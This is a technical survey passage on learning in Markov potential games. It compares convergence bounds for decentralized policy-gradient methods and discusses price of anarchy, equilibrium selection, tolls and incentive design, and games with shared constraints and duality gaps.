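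Ties are common when agents share identical resources. Suppose three users choose between links A and B, each of which takes k minutes when k users are on it. If user 1 is on A and user 3 is on B, user 2 waits 2 minutes on either link, and any probability it chooses gives an equilibrium. These equilibria form a continuous line, so the requirement that stationary policies be isolated also fails. The results of Fox and his co-authors rely on this requirement too, as do those of Zhang and colleagues without the log barrier.

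### More agents

Natural policy gradient and the projected Q-value update are two cases of the same method, mirror descent. Alatur, Barakat and He (2024), in *Independent Policy Mirror Descent for Markov Potential Games*, let each agent choose in every state the probabilities π that maximise

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,Q_i(s,a)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{Dist}\big(\pi,\pi_i(\cdot\mid s)\big).$$

This is the projected update when Dist is the squared distance between probabilities, and natural policy gradient when Dist is relative entropy, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

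The choice affects how well the method scales with the number of agents, n. All agents update at once, so each must take steps small enough that the others' changes don't make its own move a mistake. Suppose 100 agents each raise the probability of some action from 50% to 51%. Adding up these changes suggests that the probability of an event that depends on all 100 actions could shift by up to 100 percentage points. But relative entropies add up across independent agents, and a standard inequality uses their total to limit the shift to 10 points. This limit grows with √n instead of n, and so does the bound on the number of updates. Alatur and colleagues prove this for a gap that shrinks as 1/√K. Their result holds from the first update and does not depend on δ or the number of actions.

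The improvement can disappear when the potential grows with the number of agents, because the new bound contains the square of the largest stage potential and the basic method's bound contains only its first power. Rosenthal's potential is a sum over users, so it grows in proportion to n even if the delays are rescaled so that the wait with everyone on one link is always 1. The basic bound then grows as n² and the new one as n^2.5. The new method keeps its advantage when all agents share one reward between 0 and 1, because that reward is the potential and so stays in that range.

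### Taking turns

An agent that learns while the others keep their policies fixed can reuse all its data. It can therefore use the most efficient single-agent methods, which direct exploration towards states and actions it knows little about. Song, Mei and Bai (2022), in *When Can We Learn General-Sum Markov Games*, built an algorithm for episodes of H steps on this idea:

1. All agents play fixed deterministic policies for a number of episodes proportional to H²/ε², and each estimates its value.
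2. Each agent in turn runs a single-agent learning algorithm while the others keep their policies. For agent i, this takes a number of episodes proportional to H³SAᵢ/ε², where Aᵢ is its number of actions.
3. The agents play more episodes to estimate the gain from each new policy.
4. If the largest estimated gain is above ε/2, the agent with that gain adopts its new policy and the process repeats. Otherwise it stops.

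Each adopted policy raises Φ by at least about ε/4, so the process ends within $4\Phi_{\max}/\epsilon$ rounds, where $\Phi_{\max}$ is the range of Φ. The total number of episodes is proportional, apart from logarithms, to

$$\frac{\Phi_{\max}\,H^3\,S\,\sum_i A_i}{\epsilon^3}.$$

Halving ε multiplies this bound by 8, compared with 64 for the basic method. The bound also needs no mismatch coefficient, because the learning algorithm explores rare states. But it is still about 82 million episodes, ignoring constants and logarithms, for eight agents with four actions each, two states, 20-step episodes and ε = 1.

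Turn-taking requires a shared schedule, agents willing to keep their policies fixed while others learn, and a way to find the agent with the largest gain. It also wastes data, because the agents adopt only one of the eight new policies in each round.

Chen and colleagues use a similar rule with natural policy gradient. In each round, each agent runs at least 4/((1 − γ)²ε) updates with the others' policies fixed, and the agents keep only the change with the largest gain. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is at least 4,000 updates per agent. The total number of updates is proportional to 1/ε². With an oracle, all the agents can run their updates in parallel, but agents who learn from play would have to take turns.

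Song and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Even if all agents share one reward, any algorithm that learns a pure ε-Nash equilibrium needs a number of episodes at least proportional to H²ΣAᵢ/ε² in the worst case. The dependence on the sum of the agents' action counts therefore cannot be avoided, but a factor of 1/ε still separates the upper and lower bounds. Without a potential, the number of samples must grow exponentially with the number of agents, even in games with one step.

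### Learning from one's own rewards

An agent that sees only the state and its own rewards has to learn its Q-values while the other agents' policies change. Maheshwari, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Independent and Decentralized Learning in Markov Potential Games*, solve this by updating the Q-values faster than the policies. After visiting state s, playing a and receiving reward r, agent i updates

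$$q_i(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,q_i(s,a)+\alpha\,\big(r+\gamma\,v_i(s')\big),$$

where $v_i(s')$ is its current estimate of the value of the next state. It then moves its policy in s a fraction β of the way towards the action with the highest estimate. Both α and β shrink as the agent gains experience, but β shrinks faster. If α is n^(−0.6) and β is 1/n after n visits, β is about 16 times smaller after a thousand visits and 250 times smaller after a million. The Q-values therefore have time to catch up with the slowly changing policies. Agents also act at random part of the time so that they keep testing every action.

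The agents need no schedule, can use different step sizes, and don't have to know that other agents exist. Maheshwari and colleagues prove that their policies converge to the set of Nash equilibria with probability 1, as long as the transitions let the game keep returning to every state. They give no convergence rate, so the result doesn't show how long this takes.

*Convergence to Nash Equilibrium and No-regret Guarantee in (Markov) Potential Games* (Dong, Wang and Yu, 2024) gives a rate for agents who learn from their own costs in repeated episodes. After every episode, each agent estimates the slopes of its cost and blends them into a running average of earlier estimates. It then moves its policy a small step towards always playing the action that looks best in each state. This is the Frank-Wolfe method, which needs no projection. The running average reduces noise, and the older estimates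 remain useful because the policies move slowly. With the constants set to 1, after 10,000 episodes the average covers roughly the last 136 episodes, during which the policy has moved at most 9% of the way to its target.

The sum of the gaps over T episodes grows as T^(4/5), compared with T^(5/6) for the basic method. The number of episodes needed to reach an ε-Nash equilibrium is therefore proportional to 1/ε⁵ instead of 1/ε⁶. The agents can set their step sizes without knowing D, but the bound on the number of episodes grows as n^7.5, compared with n⁵ for the basic method as Dong and colleagues list it. Considering only n and ε, the new bound is smaller only when ε is below n^(−2.5), which is about 0.006 for eight agents.

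Dong and colleagues also state that an agent's own regret grows only as T^(4/5) even if the other agents act arbitrarily. This claim needs caution because it would extend to every Markov game. An agent's regret depends on its own costs and on what the others do, but not on the others' costs, so giving the others the same costs as the agent would turn any Markov game into a potential game without changing that agent's regret. Foster and colleagues proved that vanishing regret is unattainable in general Markov games, although they used a stricter test that compares an agent with policies that may use the history of the episode.

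Agents may also not know whether they have a common interest, and ordinary gradient steps can fail if they don't. An optimistic method keeps a second copy of each policy. It updates the copy with the latest slopes, then takes another step from there with the same slopes to get the policy the agent plays. In matching pennies, ordinary steps of 0.1 push the agents 2% further from the equilibrium each time, while optimistic steps of the same size bring them about 2% closer. *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* proves that a method of this kind, with a slowly updated estimate of the values, converges in two-agent games with either pure competition or identical rewards. In both cases the average gap falls as T^(−1/6).

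### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out γ, the number of states and logarithmic factors. Growth with n refers to the number of updates unless the entry mentions episodes. Except for Frank-Wolfe, it assumes that the potential has a fixed range.

| Method | What an agent needs | Updates | Episodes of play | Growth with n | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic gradient (Leonardos and colleagues) | exact slopes, or own rewards | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁶ | n | finite D |
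| Projected Q-values (*Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games*) | exact Q-values, or own rewards and features | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁵ | n | finite D; linear Q-values when learning from play |
| Natural gradient (Zhang and colleagues) | exact Q-values | 1/ε² | no bound | n | isolated stationary policies; c not too small |
| Natural gradient (Sun and colleagues) | exact Q-values | 1/ε, eventually | no bound | √n | as above, and δ stays positive |
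| Mirror descent with relative entropy (Alatur and colleagues) | exact Q-values | 1/ε² | no bound | √n | isolated stationary policies; c not too small |
| Largest gain only (Chen and colleagues) | exact Q-values | 1/ε² | no bound | none | agents compare gains |
| Turn-taking (Song and colleagues) | own rewards | 1/ε | 1/ε³ | n in episodes | timetable; agents compare gains |
| Frank-Wolfe (Dong and colleagues) | own rewards | 1/ε⁵ | 1/ε⁵ | n^7.5 | finite D |
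| Two speeds (Maheshwari and colleagues) | own rewards | no rate | no rate | unknown | game keeps returning to every state |

The method with the fewest updates needs exact Q-values, and the one with the fewest episodes needs agents to coordinate. For methods that need neither, the number of episodes scales as 1/ε to the power of 5 or more.

### Experiments

Sun and colleagues tested natural policy gradient on a one-state game with three agents, who had three, four and five actions respectively and shared a randomly generated reward. All agents started with uniform policies and used a step size of 0.1. During learning, c rose towards 1 and δ settled at a positive value. Versions with a log barrier or a similar entropy term did well at first but never reached an exact equilibrium. Random rewards almost never produce exact ties, so the assumption about δ was likely to hold in this test.

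Several papers reuse the eight-agent facility game of Leonardos and colleagues. Dong and colleagues did five runs of 1,500 episodes each, with 10 episodes per update and at most 20 periods per episode. Their agents learned the same equilibrium as in the original experiment and converged much faster than agents using the basic method. But Dong and colleagues kept the basic method's published step size of 0.0001, while their new method used a step size of 0.1 in a different kind of update. In a similar test by Sun and colleagues, natural policy gradient was the fastest of the methods compared. They searched for the best step sizes only for the softmax methods.

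Dong and colleagues' agents needed 1,500 episodes, while the turn-taking bound for a game of the same size is 82 million. This suggests that the bounds are very pessimistic, although the agents' game lacks an exact potential.

In 2021, David Mguni and co-authors studied learning with continuous states and actions. Their test problems included selfish routing, in which each agent sends traffic through a shared network at the lowest cost to itself. Sun and colleagues credit them with polynomial convergence for both Q-value updates and methods that learn values and policies together. But *Independent Policy Gradient for Large-Scale Markov Potential Games* points out that Mguni and co-authors use the term "Markov potential game" for a different class, in which each state has a potential but the whole game may not.

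### Learning without resets

Most of the methods above hold policies fixed while agents collect data, or restart the game after each episode. A road network or a queue cannot restart, and its users adapt constantly. *High-Probability Nash Regret for Decentralized Learning in Markov α-Potential Games*, a 2026 paper by S. Rasoul Etesami, analyses a version of natural policy gradient for this case. In every period, each agent observes one cost and updates its policy only in the current state. The shrinking part of the average gap falls as T^(−2/15), so halving it takes about 181 times as long. If the agents freeze their policies while they collect data, it falls as T^(−1/4), and halving it takes 16 times as long.

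These bounds hold with high probability and do not contain the mismatch coefficient, which can be as large as the number of states. They instead require that, while all agents keep trying every action, the game reaches every state within a fixed number of steps with at least some minimum probability. The bounds also contain terms that do not shrink with time, one of which depends on how much a single agent's action can change the probabilities of the next state. In the game with the overheating link, one user can alone determine whether link A fails, so this influence is at its maximum. The guarantee is most useful when each agent has little effect on the transitions, as in a large crowd.

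The same paper reviews results for agents who care about their long-run average reward instead of a discounted total. For these agents, independent gradient methods reach an ε-Nash equilibrium in a number of updates proportional to 1/ε², or with a number of samples proportional to 1/ε⁵. *Independent Learning in Performative Markov Potential Games* (2025) considers environments that change in response to the agents' policies, as when a road authority retimes its traffic lights after drivers change their routes. It proves that at least one of the policies reached during learning comes close to equilibrium, and that the policies converge in the long run.

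## Are the equilibria good for the group?

Learning methods for Markov potential games stop at an equilibrium, which may not maximise the potential Φ. The best outcome for the group is the joint policy with the highest total value, and it may not maximise Φ or even be an equilibrium.

The split into potential and dummy terms shows why. Each of the n agents has a value of Φ plus a dummy term $U_i$, so the total is

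$$\sum_i V_i=n\,\Phi+\sum_i U_i.$$

Maximising Φ ignores how the agents affect one another's dummy terms. If the agents have identical rewards, the dummy terms are zero and the total reward is n times Φ, so the maximiser of the potential is also the best outcome for the group. In other games, the maximiser can be far from the best outcome for the group. The two phones maximise their potential by both transmitting, which lowers their total rate, and the fishers who react to the stock maximise a potential by catching 71% of it per period, although catching 55% would be better for both.

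### Price of anarchy and price of stability

The price of anarchy compares the worst equilibrium with the best outcome for the group, while the price of stability uses the best equilibrium. For costs such as delays, both divide the total cost at the equilibrium by the lowest possible total, so they are at least 1. For rewards, researchers usually divide the equilibrium's total by the highest possible total, so the ratio is at most 1 and a smaller ratio means a worse equilibrium.

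The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. A thousand drivers can take either of two roads. Road 1 always takes 1 minute, and road 2 takes x/1000 minutes when x drivers use it. Road 2 is never slower than road 1, so drivers keep moving to it until at most one is left on road 1.

| Drivers on road 2 | Delay on road 2 | Total delay | Rosenthal's potential |
|---|---|---|---|
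| 500 | 0.5 | 750 | 625.25 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 999.001 | 500.5 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500.5 |

The total delay is lowest with 500 drivers on each road. The next driver to move to road 2 would save 0.499 minutes but slow 500 others by 0.001 minutes each, or 0.5 minutes in total. The driver ignores that delay and moves anyway. The price of anarchy is 1,000/750, or 4/3. The price of stability is only slightly lower, at 1.332, because even the best equilibrium leaves only one driver on road 1. Garrido-Merchán gets the same 4/3 with traffic that divides like a fluid.

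Adding a road can make every driver's trip longer, which is known as Braess's paradox. Suppose two routes each consist of a narrow road, whose delay in minutes is the fraction of the traffic on it, and a wide road that always takes 1 minute. The narrow road comes first on one route and second on the other. Traffic splits evenly and everyone takes 1.5 minutes. If the city adds a shortcut between the midpoints that takes no time, everyone uses both narrow roads and the trip takes 2 minutes.

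When delays grow linearly with traffic, the loss has a limit. Rosenthal's potential is then always between half the total delay and the total delay. The equilibrium that minimises the potential therefore has a total delay of at most twice that minimum. The minimum is no more than the potential at the group's best outcome, which is no more than the total delay there. The price of stability is therefore at most 2, and George Christodoulou and Elias Koutsoupias lowered this bound to 1.6. Other equilibria can be worse. According to *Learning in Games* (2016), the price of anarchy of congestion games with linear delays is 2.5, or 4/3 if each driver is a negligible part of the traffic. No single limit holds for all delay functions. If road 2 took (x/1000)⁸ minutes, Pigou's ratio would be 3.08, and the ratio grows without bound as the exponent rises.

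### A guarantee for games with changing states

In 2022, Chen and colleagues proved what they describe as the first price-of-anarchy bound for Markov potential games. They adapted Tim Roughgarden's notion of a smooth game. Take a joint policy π and the group's best joint policy π\*. Let one agent at a time switch to its part of π\* while the others keep π, record the switching agent's value, and add up these values over all the agents. The game is (α, β)-smooth if, from every starting state,

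$$\sum_i V_i^{\pi_i^*,\,\pi_{-i}}\;\ge\;\alpha\sum_i V_i^{\pi^*}-\beta\sum_i V_i^{\pi},$$

and the same holds for every other pair of joint policies. The condition limits how much the agents can spoil one another's plans. If π is a Nash equilibrium, no agent gains by switching, so the total value at π is at least the left side. Moving the last term across gives

$$\sum_i V_i^{\pi}\;\ge\;\frac{\alpha}{1+\beta}\sum_i V_i^{\pi^*}.$$

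With α = β = 1, every equilibrium achieves at least half of the best total. If each agent gets at least 1 − ε times the value of its best response, the guaranteed fraction becomes (1 − ε)α/(1 + (1 − ε)β).

This proof does not use the potential, so the bound holds in any smooth Markov game. The potential helps limit how many rounds can start from a low total value before the agents reach an equilibrium. Suppose the agent with the most to gain switches to its best response in each round, and let σ > 0. While the total value is below α/((1 + β)(1 + σ)) times the best possible total, the agents' possible gains add up to more than σ(1 + β) times the current total. If the potential is positive and never larger than the total value, each such round multiplies the potential by more than 1 + σ(1 + β)/n. With three agents, α = β = 1 and σ = 0.5, that factor is 4/3. If the potential can rise at most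 a hundredfold, at most 16 rounds can start from a total below one third of the best possible.

The existence of a potential does not guarantee that an equilibrium's total reward is close to the best possible. Suppose two agents each receive 10 if both choose option A, 1 if both choose option B, and nothing if they differ. Their shared reward is a potential. In the worst equilibrium, each picks A with probability 1/11 and expects 10/11, so the price of anarchy is 1/11. Replacing the 10 with a larger number can bring this ratio arbitrarily close to zero.

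Smoothness is hard to check because it involves the long-run values of all pairs of joint policies. Chen and colleagues offer a simpler sufficient condition on the rewards and transitions. For every pair of joint policies, the sum of the switching agents' immediate rewards must be at least λ times the group's reward under π\* and at most μ times the group's reward under π. This is very strict, because it means that every joint policy must earn at least λ/μ of the highest possible reward in each state. A shared channel on which a collision earns nothing does not meet the condition.

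Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Markov Games with Decoupled Dynamics*, showed that smoothness is easy to check in resource games where each agent controls and reacts to only its own state, as with the phones' batteries. If agent i switches to its part of the best joint policy, the other agents' paths do not change, so checking the rewards of a single period is enough.

Their example is a covering game, in which agents move around a grid and the group earns the value of every cell that at least one of them covers. They compared three ways to reward an agent:

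- the group's total;
- its marginal contribution, meaning the value of the cells that only it covers;
- a share of every cell it covers, where the share shrinks as more agents cover the same cell.

All three designs give a Markov potential game. The first two have the same equilibria, which achieve at least half of the best total because any agent could move to its place in the best arrangement and collect any cells there that nobody covers. With a suitable sharing rule, the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In a simulation with three agents on a 7 × 7 grid, the agents learned equilibria worth about 50 out of a possible 70, or 71%, under all three designs.

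A game can have a worse price of anarchy than any of its periods taken alone. Zhang and colleagues show this with two agents who each commit to X or Y for two periods. In the first period, both receive 2 if their choices match and nothing otherwise. In the second, both receive 1 for each agent on Y. Taken alone, the first period has a price of anarchy of 1/2 and the second has 1. Over both periods together, one equilibrium has each agent pick X with probability 3/4 and expect 1.75, while both choosing Y would give each 4. The ratio is 7/16, which is below 1/2. The single-period ratios do not apply here because an equilibrium of the whole game need not be an equilibrium of each period. Smoothness guarantees do carry over, because smoothness is a condition on all pairs of joint actions. Both periods are smooth with a guarantee of 1/3, and the whole game's ratio of 7/16 is above it.

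### Which equilibrium do the agents reach?

A bound on the worst equilibrium can be very pessimistic if learning usually reaches a better one. In the game that pays 10 or 1, let p and q be the probabilities with which agents 1 and 2 choose A. Agent 1 expects 10q from A and 1 − q from B, so under policy gradient p rises if q is above 1/11 and falls if q is below it. Likewise, q rises or falls depending on whether p is above or below 1/11. With small steps, the agents reach the equilibrium that pays 10 if p + q starts above 2/11, and the one that pays 1 if it starts below. For example, they end up with 10 each if both start at 0.1, but 1 each if both start at 0.08. Starting points chosen uniformly at random lead to the worse equilibrium only about 1.7% of the time.

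The learning method also affects the group's total reward. Chen and colleagues tested groups of two, three and five agents who shared a reward for gathering in the same local state. Overall, natural policy gradient came closest to the best possible total, and ordinary policy gradient was furthest from it.

Some learning rules select an equilibrium whatever the starting point. In log-linear learning, one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action, picking each option with probability proportional to (1/ε) raised to the power of its reward. The parameter ε is between 0 and 1, and smaller values make mistakes rarer. In the long run, the agents play each joint action with probability proportional to (1/ε) raised to the power of its potential. With ε = 0.5, the probabilities of both choosing A, both choosing B, and each of the two mismatches are in the ratio 1,024 : 2 : 1 : 1, so both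 choose A 99.6% of the time. Occasional mistakes let the agents escape the worse equilibrium, and as ε shrinks they spend almost all their time at the maximum of the potential.

*Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zardini and colleagues, 2024) extended this to Markov games with a fixed number of steps. The agents apply a rule of this kind in every state, using estimated long-run values instead of immediate rewards. The paper proved that, in a Markov potential game, log-linear learning then selects the policies that maximise the potential.

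But those policies may be poor for the group. In the paper's test game, two hunters can get 3.75 each if both hunt a stag for two rounds. Each can instead hunt a hare, which is worth 2 and is split if both hunt it. Suppose a lone hare hunter keeps the whole 2. If one hunter switches to hares in the first round, it gets 2 in that round and 1 in the next, which is 0.75 less than it would get from the stag. If the other then also switches, its total rises from 1 to 2. The two changes add up to +0.25, so the potential in the first round is higher when both hunt hares, although each then gets only 2 in total. In 100 runs of 10,000 updates, log-linear learning settled on hares.

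Jason Marden and co-authors designed a rule that led the same hunters to the stag. Each agent is either content or discontent. A content agent repeats its action, except for rare experiments. After any change, it becomes content again with a probability that rises with its reward. If it doesn't, it picks actions at random until it becomes content. The joint actions that last are those with the highest total reward, even if they are not equilibria.

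This selection requires agents to observe one another's actions and store a value for every joint action, and the theorems do not establish how long learning takes. It may take very long under Marden's rule, since a content agent experiments with probability $\epsilon^c$, where $c$ is at least the number of agents. With eight agents and $\epsilon = 0.1$, a content agent experiments at most once in 100 million updates on average.

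### Agents that condition on one another's actions

Independent agents get stuck at the equilibrium with a payoff of 1 because they cannot coordinate a switch to A. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Bayesian Network Policies in Markov Potential Games*, let agents choose in order, so that later agents can see what earlier ones picked. A Bayesian network is a diagram whose arrows show whose actions each agent sees. With no arrows, the agents act independently. In a fully connected network, each agent sees the actions of all earlier agents, so together they can produce any joint distribution over actions, just as a single planner could.

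Suppose agent 2 sees agent 1's choice in the game that pays 10 or 1. If agent 2 always picks B, agent 1 should pick B too. But if agent 1 sometimes tries A, agent 2 does better by answering A with A. Agent 1 then gets 10 for picking A and 1 for picking B. If agent 1 never tries A, agent 2 loses nothing by planning to answer A with B, so both picking B remains an equilibrium.

The general proof assumes that every agent plays every action with probability at least ν in every situation. Agent i then sees any particular combination of the earlier agents' actions with probability at least $\nu^{i-1}$. If it could answer that combination much better, it would gain noticeably by doing so, which is impossible in an ε-Nash equilibrium. This limits the possible improvement to about $\epsilon/\nu^i$. The advantage of any joint action over the current policy is agent 1's improvement, plus agent 2's given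 what agent 1 did, and so on down the line. Adding up the limits gives

$$\max_{\pi'}\Phi(\pi')-\Phi(\pi)\;\le\;M\,\epsilon\left(\frac1\nu+\frac1{\nu^2}+\dots+\frac1{\nu^n}\right),$$

where M is at least 1 and is larger if the game rarely visits some states. For independent agents, the sum of the gains from changing one agent at a time says nothing about changing them all together.

The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents because a mistake in a rare situation lowers the average reward only slightly. With ν = 0.1, the factor in brackets is 110 for two agents and about 111 million for eight. The last of eight agents may see a particular combination of the other seven's actions only once in ten million periods, so it gains almost nothing by learning the right response, even if the whole group needs it.

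A more basic problem is that the bound can't shrink to zero. If an agent's second-best action is worse than its best by δ, and the agent plays that action with probability at least ν, it can gain at least νδ by switching to its best action. So ε can't fall below νδ, and the bound can't fall below δ, or below about 11 million times δ for eight agents with ν = 0.1. Chen and colleagues assume ν and δ are fixed and positive and derive an average Nash gap that shrinks as 1/K over K updates, but under those assumptions the gap can't fall below νδ. They replace the assumption about ν with a log barrier of weight λ. However, the barrier guarantees only a minimum probability roughly proportional to λ, so the leftover term in their bound grows as λ shrinks, although the paper describes it as vanishing. The reasoning explains how conditioning on actions can lead a group out of a bad equilibrium, but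 the bounds don't show that it will in a game of realistic size.

When each agent conditions on the actions of all the agents before it, the last agent also needs a table as large as a central planner's. With eight agents and four actions each, that is 4⁷ × 4 = 65,536 probabilities per state. Sparser networks need fewer, but the proof that equilibria are near-optimal covers only the full network.

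"Optimal" here means having the highest potential, so the result helps the group only if the potential matches the group's welfare. The proof also assumes that the game still has a potential when agents react to one another's actions. This holds when all agents share the same reward, but may fail otherwise, because an agent's actions can then affect its own dummy term. If phone 2 transmits only when it detects that phone 1 is silent, phone 1 gains 1.609 by switching on, but the potential rises by only 0.916.

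### Changing the rewards

A designer can change the agents' rewards instead of how they learn. If each agent receives the sum of all agents' rewards, every agent's value equals the group's welfare, so any Markov game becomes a Markov potential game with that welfare as its potential. Adding a term that an agent cannot affect leaves its incentives unchanged, so the designer can penalize each agent for the harm it does to the others instead of giving it their full rewards.

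In Pigou's example, each driver on road 2 delays the x − 1 others there by 0.001 minutes each. Suppose the city charges each driver on road 2 a toll worth this total, (x − 1)/1000 minutes of the driver's time. Each driver's delay plus toll is then (2x − 1)/1000. Adding this up from the first driver to the last gives x²/1000, the total delay on the road, so the potential now equals the total delay. With 500 drivers on road 2, delay plus toll is 0.999 for each of them and would be 1.001 for a driver who joined them, so the equilibrium is the best split. *Adaptive Incentive Design with Learning Agents* (2024) proves that in games where the social cost has a single minimum, the Nash equilibrium is the social optimum if each agent's incentive equals its externality, which is its effect on the others' costs.

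To set such a toll, a designer must know how much each additional user slows the others, how users trade time for money and, in a game with changing states, how today's actions affect later periods. For the three users of the overheating link A with γ = 0.5, the only equilibrium split puts two users on A and one on B, and their discounted delays add up to 21.6 minutes. With one user on A and two on B, link A would never fail and the total would be 18 minutes. In the current period, a second user joining A delays the user already there by 1 minute but saves the remaining user on B 2 minutes, so a toll based on that period alone would pay people to overload the link. When outages are counted, joining A adds 4.4 minutes to the other two users' total delay, and charging for that would keep the second user away.

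A designer may be able to find the right incentives by trial. *Inducing Social Optimality in Games via Adaptive Incentive Design* (2022) analyses a planner who adjusts the incentives step by step until they equal the externalities at the resulting equilibrium. The steps have to be small. In Pigou's example without a toll, everyone takes road 2 and the externality is about 1 minute. If the city raises the toll to 1 to match, everyone leaves road 2, the externality falls to 0, and the toll returns to 0. If the city instead moves the toll a quarter of the way to the current externality each time, the toll goes from 0 to 0.25, 0.375 and 0.4375, and approaches the correct 0.5. In one of the paper's examples, where firms damage the environment, the process converges if the weight the planner puts on that damage exceeds the per-unit increase in a firm's cost.

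*Follower Agnostic Methods for Stackelberg Games* (2023) considers a planner who can see how congested each road is, but not how many people want to travel between each pair of places, and who also wants to keep tolls low. *Tolling for Constraint Satisfaction in Markov Decision Process Congestion Games* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2019) applies tolls to a game over time, in which a large population of ride-share drivers in a simulated Seattle each solve a Markov decision process. One aim was to move the equilibrium towards the highest total output.

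If the potential equals the group's welfare, the best outcome is an equilibrium, so the price of stability is 1. But bad equilibria can remain, so this choice does not always give the best guarantee. Suppose sites A and B are each worth 1. Agent 1 can cover either, but agent 2 can cover only A or a worthless site. If each agent receives its marginal contribution, it is an equilibrium for agent 1 to cover A and agent 2 to cover the worthless site, and the group gets 1 instead of 2. Under the sharing rule with the 63% guarantee, two agents on the same site each receive 0.418 of its value, so agent 2 moves to A, agent 1 moves to B, and the group gets 2.

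The sharing rule can also destroy a good equilibrium. Suppose the sites are worth 1 and 0.4 and both agents can reach both. The agent at the lesser site gets 0.4 but would get 0.418 by joining the other agent, so it moves, and the group gets 1 instead of 1.4. The designer accepts this loss in the best case to improve the worst case. *Distributed control and game design* (Paccagnan, 2018) derives an exact formula for the price of anarchy of a class of resource allocation games as a function of the agents' rewards. With this formula, a designer can find the rewards with the best worst-case guarantee by solving a linear program.

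## What changes when the agents share a hard limit?

A toll discourages use of a shared resource, but it does not guarantee that total use stays below a given level. Some systems need that guarantee. A regulator may cap the total interference in a frequency band, and drones may have to keep their risk of collision below a set level. The link capacities in the relay game were limits of this kind, but a central solver enforced them before the network went into operation. Agents that learn their own policies have to respect a limit that depends on all of their actions.

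Alatur, He and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games*, introduced the model for this case. Each period produces a reward for every agent and also a cost c(s, a), which is the same for everyone. The joint policy π must keep the expected total of this cost at or below a threshold α:

$$V_c^{\pi}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t\gamma^t c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le\alpha.$$

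A joint policy that meets the shared limit is feasible. The limit applies to an average, so drones that meet a limit of 0.1 collisions per flight may still collide on one flight in ten.

Each agent's allowed policies now depend on the others' policies, because the more of the limit the others use, the less remains for that agent. The definition of equilibrium therefore changes to a constrained, or generalised, Nash equilibrium, which is a feasible joint policy from which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while keeping the joint policy feasible.

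As in games without a limit, maximising the potential Φ over the feasible joint policies gives an equilibrium, provided all the agents share the same limit. Jordan and Kamgarpour (2025), in *Nash Equilibria in Games with Playerwise Concave Coupling Constraints*, note that an equilibrium may not exist if each agent has its own limit.

### Dividing one unit between two agents

Suppose two agents take amounts $x_1$ and $x_2$ of a resource, each between 0 and 1, and each agent's payoff is the amount it takes. Without a shared limit, the only equilibrium is for both to take 1. With a shared limit, their total cannot exceed 1. If the total is below 1, either agent gains by taking more. If it is exactly 1, neither can take more, and taking less would lower an agent's payoff. Every split that uses the whole unit is therefore an equilibrium, including the one in which agent 1 takes everything.

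The potential, $x_1+x_2$, is 1 at all of these splits, so maximising it does not select one. If the payoffs are $\sqrt{x_1}$ and $\sqrt{x_2}$, the potential has a single maximum, 1.41, at the equal split. But every other split is also an equilibrium, because neither agent can take more without breaking the limit. When agent 1 takes everything, the total payoff is 1 instead of 1.41.

These equilibria differ in the agents' multipliers, which measure how much a little more of the resource would be worth to each agent. With square-root payoffs and a split of 0.9 and 0.1, it would be worth 0.53 per unit to agent 1 and 1.58 to agent 2. The two values are equal only at the equal split. *Convergence Rate of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Learning in Strongly Monotone Games* (2025) focuses on equilibria with a common multiplier, called variational equilibria.

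### Putting a price on the limit

The usual way to handle a limit is to charge for it. If every agent pays λ for each unit of the shared cost, its reward becomes $r_i-\lambda c$. Alatur and colleagues show that the result is an ordinary Markov potential game with the potential

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=\Phi(\pi)+\lambda\,(\alpha-V_c^{\pi}).$$

When one agent deviates, the change in the shared cost enters its own value and L in the same way, so all the learning methods for games without limits apply. The agents find an equilibrium at the current price. The price then rises if the cost is above α and falls if it is below. With square-root payoffs, a price of about 0.71 makes each agent choose half a unit.

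The price does not work when each agent's payoff equals the amount it takes. Each agent takes a full unit if the price is below 1 and nothing if it is above 1. At exactly 1, each agent is indifferent between all amounts, so both may take a full unit.

A worse problem can arise when the agents choose their actions at random. For any feasible policy, the term $\lambda(\alpha-V_c^{\pi})$ is zero or positive, so the maximum of L is at least as high as the best feasible value of Φ. The lowest such maximum over all $\lambda \ge 0$ is called the dual value, and strong duality holds when it equals the best feasible value. Strong duality holds for problems with one agent under mild conditions, but Alatur and colleagues give a two-agent example where it fails.

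Each agent picks option 1 or 2. Both receive 3 if both pick option 1, 4 if both pick option 2, and 2 if their picks differ. The cost is 1 if both pick option 2 and zero otherwise, and its expected value must be at most ½. If the agents pick option 2 with probabilities p and q, the expected reward is

$$3-p-q+3pq,$$

and the expected cost is pq. The best feasible choice is p = q = √½ ≈ 0.71, with a reward of 3.09.

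The maximum of L is the larger of 3 + λ/2, when both agents pick option 1, and 4 − λ/2, when both pick option 2. This maximum is lowest at λ = 1, where it equals 3.5, which is 0.41 above the best feasible reward of 3.09. No value of λ leads the agents to that reward. When λ is below 1, L is highest if both pick option 2, which breaks the limit. When λ is above 1, L is highest if both pick option 1, which earns only 3.

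The agents could earn 3.5 within the limit if they both watched the same coin toss and picked option 1 on heads and option 2 on tails. Agents who randomise separately cannot do this, because they sometimes pick different options. *On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) proves that when all agents share one reward, a duality gap exists exactly when every optimal joint policy needs this kind of correlation. The paper's bound on how far the price method breaks the limit includes a term proportional to the gap, and this term does not shrink with more updates.

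Even when there is no gap between the best feasible reward and the dual value, the price may lead to a bad policy. Alatur and colleagues change the reward for differing picks from 2 to 3, which makes both values 3.5. At the price of 1, L is the same for every joint policy, so maximizing it does not rule out policies that break the limit. It also does not rule out both agents tossing coins, which is feasible but not an equilibrium, because either agent would gain by always picking option 2.

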